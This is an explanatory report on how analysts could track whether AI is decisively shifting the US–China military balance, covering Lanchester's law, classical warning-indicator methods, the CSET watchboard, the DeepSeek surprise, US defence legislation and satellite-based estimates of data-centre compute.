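# Indicators for tracking an AI-driven shift in the great-power military balance

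## What a decisive shift would be and what an indicator can show

Governments have long tried to judge which of two rival powers would win a war between them. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because it may change how well weapons find their targets, how fast commanders plan and how many weapons a country can afford, possibly faster than defence ministries revise their estimates. Analysts therefore look for indicators, which are observable events or quantities that provide evidence for or against such a change. Intelligence services watch prepared lists of indicators so that they can warn decision-makers in time to act, a practice they call indications and warning. The most important comparison is between the United States and China, which train the most capable AI models and could fight each other over Taiwan. Most of the evidence on how AI performs in combat comes from the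 war between Russia and Ukraine.

### The balance as a relation between two sides

The military balance is the relative ability of two states or alliances to win a specified war at a specified time and place. Changing the war, the time or the place can change the winner. For example, the US Navy might hold the advantage in the middle of the Pacific and lose it within range of the missiles on China's coast. Andrew Marshall, who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, complained in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966) that most attempts to measure military power merely tabulate men and weapons, leaving out "the actual capabilities of the forces of one country to deal with another".

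Tables of chips and models can lead to the same mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that rival governments will therefore probably disagree about its effect on the balance.

A decisive shift gives one side a better than even chance of winning a war it would previously have lost or drawn, before the other side can copy or counter the advantage. If China's chance of taking Taiwan rose from 20 to 40 per cent, every defence ministry in the region would have reason to worry, but the shift would not be decisive because China would still be more likely to fail. A drone that defeats today's air defences would not produce a decisive shift either if the opponent fielded a counter before anyone could exploit the gap.

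The military balance would shift decisively if China became able to take Taiwan, or if the United States became able to stop an invasion that it could not have stopped before, even with both nuclear arsenals intact and unused. Writers on advanced AI often have a much larger change in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead that its holder could maintain indefinitely, and cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects such a lead to prevail even against nuclear deterrents. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says this would take a sudden leap in military capability that also undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. A decisive shift requires neither, so a government that waited for both would get its warning too late.

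### From chips to results in war

A lead in AI becomes a military lead only through a series of steps, and a country can lead at one step and trail at the next. Developers use chips to train and run models, engineers build the models into military software and weapons, units train with them, and those units win or lose in combat.

The first link runs from chips to models. How fast models improve depends in large part on compute, the computing power available to train and run them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, observes that the developers who first reached important levels of capability were those who spent enormously on compute, though better algorithms have also brought rapid progress. Rivals can erode the resulting lead through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. *The Pentagon's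 AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries can use this method to copy the logic of publicly released models without breaking into Pentagon systems.

Limits on weight, power and time restrict which AI models a weapon can use. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the best object-detection models that can run on a drone's own computer perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and that reasoning models take far longer to decide than a battlefield permits. Simpler AI, which doesn't require the world's best model, has done better. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies guidance modules at $300 a drone, and Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the think tank CSIS that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. *The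 LLM Mirage* (2026) concludes more generally that military effect comes from changing the rate at which two forces destroy each other, and that a model's size is a poor guide to that effect.

Next, soldiers have to use what the engineers deliver. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an unready force to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including culture, bureaucracy, industry, testing and oversight, and recalls that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed of adoption depends on organizational change as well as money. Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that which states gain a transformative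 advantage depends more on their capacity to spread a technology than on their capacity to invent it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise attributes the American gap to institutions rather than technology. Steckler thinks a major war would lower most of these barriers, but perhaps too late to matter, because mass production and new doctrine take time however urgent the need.

The last link, from trained units to results, failed in the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. According to an official whom Steckler cites, computer vision in the Maven targeting system raised the number of targets that US forces could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The comparison is rough because processing and strikes are different measures, but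 the gap suggests that something other than target processing had become the constraint. Despite the reported fiftyfold gain in processing, the strikes did not bring strategic success, and Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the campaign as another failure of strategic air power, AI-aided or not.

### Sudden and slow routes

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented RAND's distinction between wonder weapons and systemic shifts to a US Senate subcommittee. Both start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A wonder weapon is a decisive capability that emerges suddenly and gives an advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that one strike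 disables the enemy's ability to retaliate. A systemic shift happens when whole militaries adopt AI at scale and the terms of competition change. The history of military innovation suggests that a systemic shift would favour the side that adopts AI well over the side that invents it first.

A systemic shift requires factories, contracts, new units and exercises, which take years and are hard to hide. A wonder weapon might instead begin as a discovery inside a data centre. Pruet and colleagues are uncertain whether AI could make significant discoveries there while leaving outsiders almost nothing to observe. In their hypothetical case, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so the decade to 2040 brings a century's worth of progress while the United States is still putting to sea missile submarines whose safety depends on being hard to find. Someone would still have to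 build and lay the sensors, so even a wonder weapon would pass through the later links of the chain, only faster. A slow shift can also be decisive if the losing side responds even more slowly.

The main dispute is over how large a lead in AI would have to be to prove decisive. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of mere months could be enough if AI progress became explosive, because months might then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival equipped with current AI but not one only slightly behind, and that military strength may continue to depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also cautions that a state with AGI would have to apply it, at a lower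 cost than the alternatives, and that converting it into power could sometimes prove unworkable. RAND (2026) treats the race to develop AGI and the race to draw military benefit from AI as separate contests.

The disagreement is about whether military effect rises smoothly or in steps as AI capability grows. A small lead in capability would give a small advantage if the rise is smooth, but could give a large one if it comes in steps. Pruet and colleagues give a reason to expect steps in at least one area, planning. Many operations contain traps, moves that look attractive and turn out badly only after further moves. A staff avoids the trap if its software searches far enough ahead, but falls into it if the search stops one move short. More compute may thus change nothing for a while and then a great deal at once. The combat record so far, in Ukraine and Iran, fits a smooth rise better. It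 is weak evidence about systems that nobody has yet used in war, and a warning list that covered only a gradual shift would rely on it too heavily.

### Quantity against quality, and Lanchester's law

The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides the systemic route into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It recommends that US forces use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, which in effect means changing how they fight.

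The argument for mass is based on mathematics that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose Blue has B aircraft, each destroying b Red aircraft an hour, and Red has R aircraft, each destroying r Blue aircraft an hour.

1. Red loses bB aircraft an hour, and Blue loses rR.
2. The sides are evenly matched when both shrink by the same fraction each hour, so that neither gains on the other: bB/R = rR/B.
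3. Multiplying both sides by B and by R gives bB² = rR².

Fighting strength is therefore unit effectiveness times the square of numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If Red has three times as many aircraft as Blue, each Blue aircraft must be nine times as effective as a Red one for Blue to match Red's strength.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND study, traces the number nine to Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945, which had a lethality advantage of roughly nine to one over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that advantage. In the study's modern version, 300 superb aircraft meet 950 cheap ones with a ninth of their effectiveness. The strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so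 the cheap force wins. The difference between the two strengths stays constant during the battle, so the winner ends with the square root of 92,500, or about 304 aircraft. The nine-to-one figure compares killing rates per aircraft and does not predict the ratio of losses. With these numbers, the superb force opens the battle by destroying fewer than three aircraft for each one it loses.

AI can make combat aircraft cheaper. A robotic fighter needs no cockpit or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. A RAND paper estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 robots would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. For equal spending, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times (4.7 squared) as effective as a robot to break even. The paper puts the limit of what quality can achieve against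 a sophisticated opponent at probably nine to one. However, that limit rests on a single pairing of aircraft from 1945, which is weak evidence, and AI could also widen the gap in quality, for example through better sensors on the expensive aircraft.

The law also assumes that every unit can see and reach every enemy unit, fire shifts instantly from a destroyed target to a live one, effectiveness never changes, nobody runs out of ammunition, no reinforcements arrive, and both sides fight to the end. Real forces break all of these conditions. Aircraft far from their bases cannot all join the fight, a salvo of missiles does its damage all at once, and a long war depends on replacing losses, which the equations omit. The law fails most when the two sides cannot see their targets and fire into an area instead. Extra units then give the enemy more to hit, and strength becomes effectiveness times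 the number of units, rather than times the square of that number. In the same example, the 300 superb aircraft would have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and would win easily. Whether mass beats quality therefore depends partly on how well each side can find the other's units.

### Hiding, command and cyber

AI helps the finder by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. RAND researchers expect it to help the hider as well, and perhaps more. ScienceBlog describes their "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys and false radio traffic and move real forces while no satellite is overhead. The researchers argue that fusing sensor data is an NP-hard problem, one for which no amount of processing power guarantees a timely answer. This gives a hider only limited protection, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases and a targeting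 officer needs only a good enough answer in ordinary ones. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information that its sensors never collected. However, if deception proves more effective than detection, combat moves towards area fire and the case for mass weakens, so the study's advice to pursue both deception and mass needs testing in each theatre.

The RAND authors expect mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, to survive rather than give way to a single AI general or a swarm without a headquarters. They argue that forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and that faster thinking does not remove this difference. This would favour armies that already delegate. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ... Conflict* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga,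 Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds a tension in the writings of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, between the growing demands of future war on human decision-makers and the pull of central control.

Cyber attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must cover them all. AI could reverse that advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws, although an intruder who took over an AI security system would gain access to the whole network. Mitre's wonder weapon would instead favor the attacker. Both forecasts could be right, but for different years. Attackers can search old code as soon as they have a capable model, whereas defenders must rewrite and reinstall it, which takes armed forces a long time. The danger would then be greatest after attackers have such a model and before defenders have replaced the old code.

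### Thresholds that a later reader could check

A forecast that AI will "transform warfare" is too vague to turn out false. A forecast for each route to a decisive shift must specify a date, a theatre and an observable result. The values below are illustrative, and an analyst may prefer others, as long as they choose them before seeing the evidence.

| Route | Deadline | Theatre | Observable result |
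|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity against quality | End of 2030 | Taiwan Strait and airfields within 1,000 km | One side bases three times as many combat aircraft there as the other, uncrewed ones included, and combat or instrumented exercises put the other's edge per aircraft below nine to one |
| Hiding against finding | End of 2030 | Philippine Sea | In war, or in an exercise with decoys, one side tracks over half of the opposing warships for three days without a break, and the other side cannot match it |
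| Command | End of 2029 | Eastern Ukraine | For three months one army strikes newly found targets in a quarter of the time its enemy needs, despite jamming, and takes ground it had failed to take before |
| Cyber offence against defence | End of 2028 | Taiwan, Guam and US bases in Japan | In a crisis or an officially reported test, an attack stops military logistics networks for 72 hours and units miss their deployment dates |
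| Wonder weapon under the sea | End of 2035 | North Pacific and South China Sea | One side follows the other's missile submarines throughout their patrols, and the other withdraws them to port or to defended waters |

Crossing one threshold would show that a route is open. The Ukrainian row concerns a different pair of armies, so it could only show that faster command wins ground somewhere. A decisive shift would change who would win a war, and short of war, the closest way to test that is a war game. A fair test would have three conditions. First, by the end of 2030, two unconnected institutes repeat an earlier game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with current forces, and the usual winner changes. Second, the earlier winner returns when the umpires remove the AI-native systems, those designed around AI that would lose their main function without it. Third, the side that loses with current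 forces is more than two years from fielding its nearest remedy. Game designers have to assume how well the new weapons work, so the result is only as good as the trials and combat data behind that assumption.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify recession indicators by timing. Builders apply for fewer permits before a recession begins, so permits are a leading indicator. Payroll employment falls during the recession, so it is a coincident indicator. The average time unemployed people spend looking for work keeps rising after the recession ends, so it is a lagging indicator. A fall in permits gives the earliest warning but also the most false alarms, because builders also apply for fewer permits when interest rates rise, even if no recession follows.

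Military indicators can lead, coincide with or lag the shift they are meant to show. Chip purchases come years before any effect on a battlefield, and much can go wrong in between. The arrival of trained units with AI-native weapons roughly coincides with the shift. Victories and captured ground lag it, so they come too late to serve as a warning, except to a third country watching the war. How far ahead each indicator runs has to be established from evidence. An indicator's value depends as much on whether the same observation would have been made without a shift as on its timing. The United States and China would both be buying more AI chips even if neither expected the balance to move, so rising purchases alone are weak evidence of a shift.

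Comparing such purchases requires a common unit, because countries use chips of very different speeds. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) arithmetic operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. Ten thousand chips with 40 per cent of the H100's speed count as 4,000 H100-equivalents. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, is measured by its total number of operations rather than by operations per second.

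A national total in H100-equivalents describes only the first link of the chain. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that go slightly further. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep delivering model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and that capacity being up and running. In a short war, this delay could matter more than the total, because a country with millions of chips scattered among commercial data centres might have less compute available to its commanders in the first week than a rival with far fewer chips already connected to its military networks.

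## Building a warning list

After defining a decisive shift, an analyst has to decide what to watch. US intelligence agencies began compiling formal lists in about 1948 of things the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. The standard account of the method is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened, declassified version of a handbook that Cynthia Grabo wrote in the early 1970s after more than two decades as a US warning analyst.

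### The classical method

Grabo distinguishes between indicators and indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take before going to war, such as calling up reservists. An indication is information that the adversary is taking that step, such as a photograph, a rumour or the absence of something that usually happens. The list contains the indicators, and analysts search incoming reports for indications.

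Analysts first list what any country planning an attack must do: supply its forces, move or alert them, and give the order. They then add steps from the adversary's military doctrine and from its behaviour in recent crises. Western agencies, for example, refined their lists after watching the Soviet Union prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

They then break each step into parts that somebody could observe. "Mobilization of manpower" becomes a dozen or more separate actions, and each needs a collector, such as an embassy or a satellite, that can observe it. In Grabo's experience, field collectors often kept the list in a safe and rarely consulted it. But when something began to happen, they needed to know exactly what to look for in their area, and where.

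A threshold is the observation that will count as a change, and analysts can sometimes take one from the adversary's own rules. If the law limits peacetime recalls of reservists to three months, for example, and they are still in uniform in the fourth, the government may have passed a secret wartime decree. Few thresholds are this clear. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unambiguous sign of a coming war and were still arguing after 90 minutes.

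A threshold can also be too strict. In the summer of 1950, reports reached Washington that large numbers of Chinese troops were moving north, towards Korea. The analysts who kept the official tally of foreign forces would not record a move until they knew which units had made it. China entered the war that autumn. Grabo uses the case to show how such rules can delay a warning by weeks.

Finally, analysts report what has changed. The tool Grabo favours most is a chronology that arranges events by the date they happened, not the date they were reported, because apparently unrelated steps may have begun in the same week. A change in probability is also worth reporting before there is proof. By one statistical technique that Grabo describes, the odds against Soviet strategic missiles being in Cuba were more than 3 to 1 in mid-September 1962 and had fallen to even by the end of the first week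 of October. US intelligence discovered the missiles a week later.

### Why the method suited troop movements

Large armies have to prepare before they can fight. Preparation is expensive, and much of it is visible. A government can threaten its neighbour with little effort, but calling up half a million reservists takes workers from the economy and shows that leaders are serious, though perhaps only about defence. Armies also tend to follow their manuals, so an analyst who has read them knows roughly what comes next.

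Even so, the method often failed. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops to Cuba, with equipment for whole missile regiments, and no rumour of their departure reached the West. East Germany achieved almost complete surprise when it closed the border inside Berlin in August 1961, although Western intelligence collection was better there than anywhere else in the communist world. Grabo also warns against trusting a long record of quiet reports. Things are normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an agency that received no information could report "nothing unusual" every day and usually be right.

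Analysts even had trouble with the order of events. Early lists sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but most later lists dropped these categories. Some Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May, whereas the preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt of 1956 took only days. A label such as "leading indicator" therefore describes only the usual order, and an analyst who uses it to date a shift may be badly wrong.

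### What AI takes away

Preparations for an AI-driven shift look much less like preparations for war. Data centres are large and expensive, but one built for office software uses the same concrete and chips as one built for the armed forces. An army can also give thousands of drones a better targeting model through a software update, without moving any units.

Classical warning analysts knew that the end state they were watching for was an attack, but the end state of advanced AI is in dispute. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) complained that there were no ready-made indicators for "general" AI because experts neither agreed on the goal nor had precedents to guide them. Analysts can partly make up for the lack of an agreed end state by setting dated thresholds for each route to a shift in the military balance.

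The lack of past cases is harder to fix. No country has yet won a decisive advantage through AI, so analysts cannot study what rivals could have seen a year earlier. In 2008, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, distinguished the few "capability surprises" that a country should anticipate because of their likely impact from those that emerge from many possibilities, seemingly without warning. A warning list can cover the first kind, but for the second it can at best include a reminder to keep track of oddities that analysts cannot explain.

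An AI list has to be broader than Grabo's in one respect. Warning analysts dropped very slow preparations, such as a programme to build submarines, because they were little help in judging whether a war was about to start. A shift in the military balance concerns who would win a war, and a submarine programme is excellent evidence of that. Many later steps towards an AI-driven shift, such as opening factories, forming units and holding exercises, are as visible as they were in the Cold War. AI weakens the method most at the earliest steps, where analysts hope to get their first warning.

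### CSET's watchboard

Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to build a warning system for that early part of the chain. Their prototype "watchboard" was meant to show who in China was taking what steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant software that can cope with unfamiliar situations. It used a database of institutions and scientists, starting with about 30 organizations that worked on machine learning, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers. The team added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, and contributors to Chinese academic journals.

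The researchers compiled one list of general signs, including new buildings, bigger budgets, suspicious purchases and the "disappearance" of important scientists, a second of research topics that might cause trouble, and a third of keywords in English and Chinese. They planned to keep 100 to 200 keywords, including scientists' names, and to run them regularly against the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, news feeds and the web. Each match would alert a human analyst.

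The CSET team's success story is Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis led an "artificial brain" project until 2011. A worldwide survey of AGI programmes removed the university from its list in 2017. When the team searched again in 2021, it found a reinvigorated AI institute with unusually many tenured or tenure-track posts, and 93 papers that Xiamen researchers had written with colleagues at the technology company Tencent. The team concluded that AGI research was probably returning to Xiamen, but admitted that it had found no "hot" programme there. Most of the evidence would also fit an ordinary department growing with its field. The team chose Xiamen because of its history, so the search did not test whether a watchboard could detect activity at a place not already under suspicion.

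Wuhan was a better test, and the team failed it. In 2020 the team had compiled Chinese state grants for brain-related AI projects. The average was under $120,000, but two grants to professors at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan were worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million. The team treated both as outliers and excluded them from its totals. It then missed the opening of the Wuhan Artificial Intelligence Computing Center in May 2021, and took notice only when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city. A mid-2021 count of papers showed that one school at Wuhan University had ranked second in China for AI articles in Chinese journals in 2020, and first in 2015.

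The CSET researchers already had the grant data, so better collection would not have helped. They set aside one professor's funding, which was more than 85 times the usual sum, as statisticians often do with values that would distort an average. Grabo advises analysts to keep an anomaly on file until someone has explained it. Analysts building a warning list should do the same, and someone should have asked why the professor had received so much.

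The keywords also included "mind uploading" and "brain transplant" but not "large language model", although the same report described a Baidu language model with 260 billion parameters. The team expected to revise the list and proposed a permanent staff of eleven to do this and the other work. The team said China's network for monitoring foreign science and technology, which focuses mainly on the United States, employed about 100,000 people.

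### The DeepSeek surprise

The next surprise came from DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023, after CSET had published its report. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. R1 outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek said it had spent far less on development than the leading American companies.

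Many signs of DeepSeek's progress had been public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, notes that Chinese media had praised the company since 2023 and reported its pursuit of AGI and its new office of 1,950 square metres. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered model developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

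These signs differ greatly in value. Many failed start-ups also had admiring press coverage and large offices, and Hangzhou's subsidies could have pointed to any of the city's many companies. SemiAnalysis's work was better evidence because it dealt with what DeepSeek could do. A warning list should have prompted analysts who saw the weak signs to test the company's models directly.

Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had not turned their initial research into a warning, but much of their work is secret, and they may have issued one that nobody read. In Grabo's view, that would still be a failure, because a warning exists only once policymakers know they have received it.

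The main problem was probably analysis rather than collection, since the company and its models were in plain view. DeepSeek also surprised many of America's leading AI developers, who had strong commercial reasons to study a rival and did not depend on intelligence briefings. Experts widely assumed that the best models required enormous compute and that Chinese companies mostly imitated American ones, so they gave too little weight to evidence against either belief. Grabo likewise attributes most warning failures to faulty or incomplete analysis of information that agencies already had.

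Policymakers' attention probably mattered too. The Cipher Brief reports that intelligence agencies still devoted most of their resources to traditional threats, and that their analysts had to clear bureaucratic hurdles before contacting American companies. The Cipher Brief's *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, an account of a book by John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who both served in US intelligence, traces a longer decline to the loss of the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, too much emphasis on current news, and less specialized training. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures. DeepSeek fits somewhere in between, because some people saw the development but few understood what it meant.

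The opposite error often follows a surprise. Many of the US officials who were most surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia then began to worry that the Soviet Union might invade Romania as well, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border. DeepSeek's models gave analysts reason to revise their estimates of the cost of capable AI, but did not by themselves show that the PLA had become more likely to win a war.

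### The official watch

Congress has since given the Pentagon part of the task. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The committee must assess where adversaries' AI technology, operations and doctrine are heading, including any pursuit of AGI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public. The provision's full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

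The committee's remit usefully covers most of the chain from models to military results. But its members are mostly deputy service chiefs and under secretaries, it has to meet only once every three months, and its authority expires at the end of 2027. It can ask for a warning list and act on one, but someone else will have to maintain it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also describes a neighbouring section that bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's systems but allows case-by-case waivers for research and evaluation, so analysts can still test them.

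Representative Harrigan of North Carolina has proposed a way to supply the missing staff. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, would create a permanent cell under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries continuously. The cell would produce a classified assessment at least once a year and maintain a database of Chinese military AI programmes, key people, suppliers and expected timelines. It would have to employ experts in Chinese military modernization, AI and intelligence analysis. These duties closely resemble CSET's design, but the cell would also have access to secret reporting.

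It is unclear whether Harrigan's proposal has survived. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. The cell will be established by law only if the final act includes it. Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House Intelligence Committee approved a separate bill in July that gives priority to AI and to open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly or commercially available material.

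The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment appears too rarely to serve as an alarm. Three months after the latest edition, issued in March 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, they said it was months rather than years away and urged leaders to make sure their cyber defences would work in a real incident.

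The bulletin told organizations to prepare but did not identify which great power would gain from the new capability. If attackers everywhere benefit before defenders repair their software, the United States and China could both become more vulnerable without the balance between them changing. Axios also reported that Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected, so the agencies were still underestimating foreign developers a year and a half after DeepSeek.

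### A model list

The list below covers every stage from chips to results in war. Analysts should apply it to the United States as well as China. Its thresholds are again illustrative. Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. AI research automation is the share of the work of improving AI that AI systems do.

| Observable | Threshold | Source | Finding that would count against a shift |
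|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of US to Chinese AI compute, in H100-equivalents | Doubles or halves within a year | Chip sales, customs records, satellite images | Much of the new compute has no power supply |
| Gap between the two countries' best models on unpublished tests | China takes the lead, or falls more than 18 months behind | Independent testers | The old gap returns with the next release |
| Pace of progress as AI research automation rises | A frontier developer makes a normal year's progress in three months | Developers' papers, outside evaluators | Extra chips explain the gain |
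| State control of a frontier developer | The armed forces get first call on a tenth of its compute | Laws, company filings | Commercial users still get priority in practice |
| Orders for AI-native systems | A follow-on order ten times the size of the trial order | Budgets, contracts, tenders | The buyer cancels, or deliveries run a year late |
| Output of AI-guided drones and munitions | Exceeds expected wartime losses for three months | Factory images, imports of parts, wreckage | The enemy can cut off an essential part |
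| Units organized around AI-native systems | A full brigade, air wing or flotilla trains with them for a year | Manuals, military newspapers, images of bases | The unit goes back to its old procedures |
| Performance against jamming and decoys | Success in three consecutive exercises or three months of combat | Test reports, combat video, accounts from both sides | Success ends when the opponent changes tactics |
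| Silence in a field that could produce a wonder weapon, such as undersea sensing | Half the leading authors stop publishing within a year | Journals, conference programmes, patents | The authors have changed jobs or subjects |
| Time needed to repair software flaws that AI discovers | For six months, one side's military networks take twice as long as the other's | Security notices, incident reports | The slower side isolates the vulnerable networks |
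| Time the rival needs to field a counter | More than two years | The rival's budgets, trials and combat record | A working counter appears sooner |

The rival's response time matters for every other entry, because a change that the rival can counter within months is not decisive. Each entry also needs a named person who checks it on a fixed date and records when the underlying event happened. An analyst with such a list in January 2025 would have reported at once that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models, and that earlier estimates of the compute required were probably too high. The analyst would then have searched PLA tenders, units and exercises for signs that the new models had reached the armed forces.

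## Collecting evidence from open sources

Analysts outside the intelligence agencies track the indicators on a warning list mostly through open-source intelligence. They rarely see the thing they want to measure, so they rely on indirect evidence. For example, they see cooling towers and infer that a site houses AI chips, or see a gap in trade figures and infer smuggling.

### Images of data centres, factories and test ranges

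An analyst can pick out the parts of a large data centre in satellite photographs with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them: a wide, flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators, and chillers or cooling towers with fans on top. A similar hall surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

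Analysts can check company announcements against photographs taken months apart. Khazna, which builds data centres in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and part of the foundation was still bare in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

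Once a data centre is built, its exterior changes little, so ordinary photographs reveal less. Infrared sensors could help, because a working data centre gives off heat from its roof, chillers and substation. The Federation of American Scientists suggests trying the HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, whose thermal images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. A warm roof probably means that machines are drawing power, but it doesn't show whether they are training an AI model or streaming video. The sun also heats idle roofs, so images taken at night are more useful.

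Analysts watch drone factories for new halls, fuller car parks and lorries at the loading bays. These signs can lead them to overestimate or underestimate military production, because a large new hall may be half empty or make crop-spraying drones, and a basement workshop may assemble military drones unseen. Analysts also watch test ranges for launchers, craters and targets. In 2021 the satellite company Maxar photographed full-size outlines of American warships in China's Taklamakan desert. The outlines suggested that the PLA wanted to practise hitting such ships, but they did not show how often it hit them or whether AI guided the missiles.

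### From cooling towers to computing power at Horinger

The research group Epoch AI used such images to estimate the compute at a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The analysts started with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because its buildings had few or no cooling towers, and modern AI servers have more than ten times the industry-average power density. Four buildings remained after this exclusion.

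1. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so cooling equipment shows how much power the chips can use. The analysts estimated the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and size, multiplied by the number of units, and divided by an allowance for other heat, such as that from lighting. The result for the four buildings was 286 megawatts (MW).
2. Not every rack is full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry for the site, applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the district, which gives 216 MW. Three of the four buildings were running, and they account for 170 MW.
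3. Satellites cannot see chips. The analysts took estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that four months pass between sale and installation. They concluded that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100 (the resemblance to the occupancy rate is a coincidence). That makes roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the older chips bring the total to 81,000.
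5. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7 per cent of its capacity.

Small details in the satellite images were evidence that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between.

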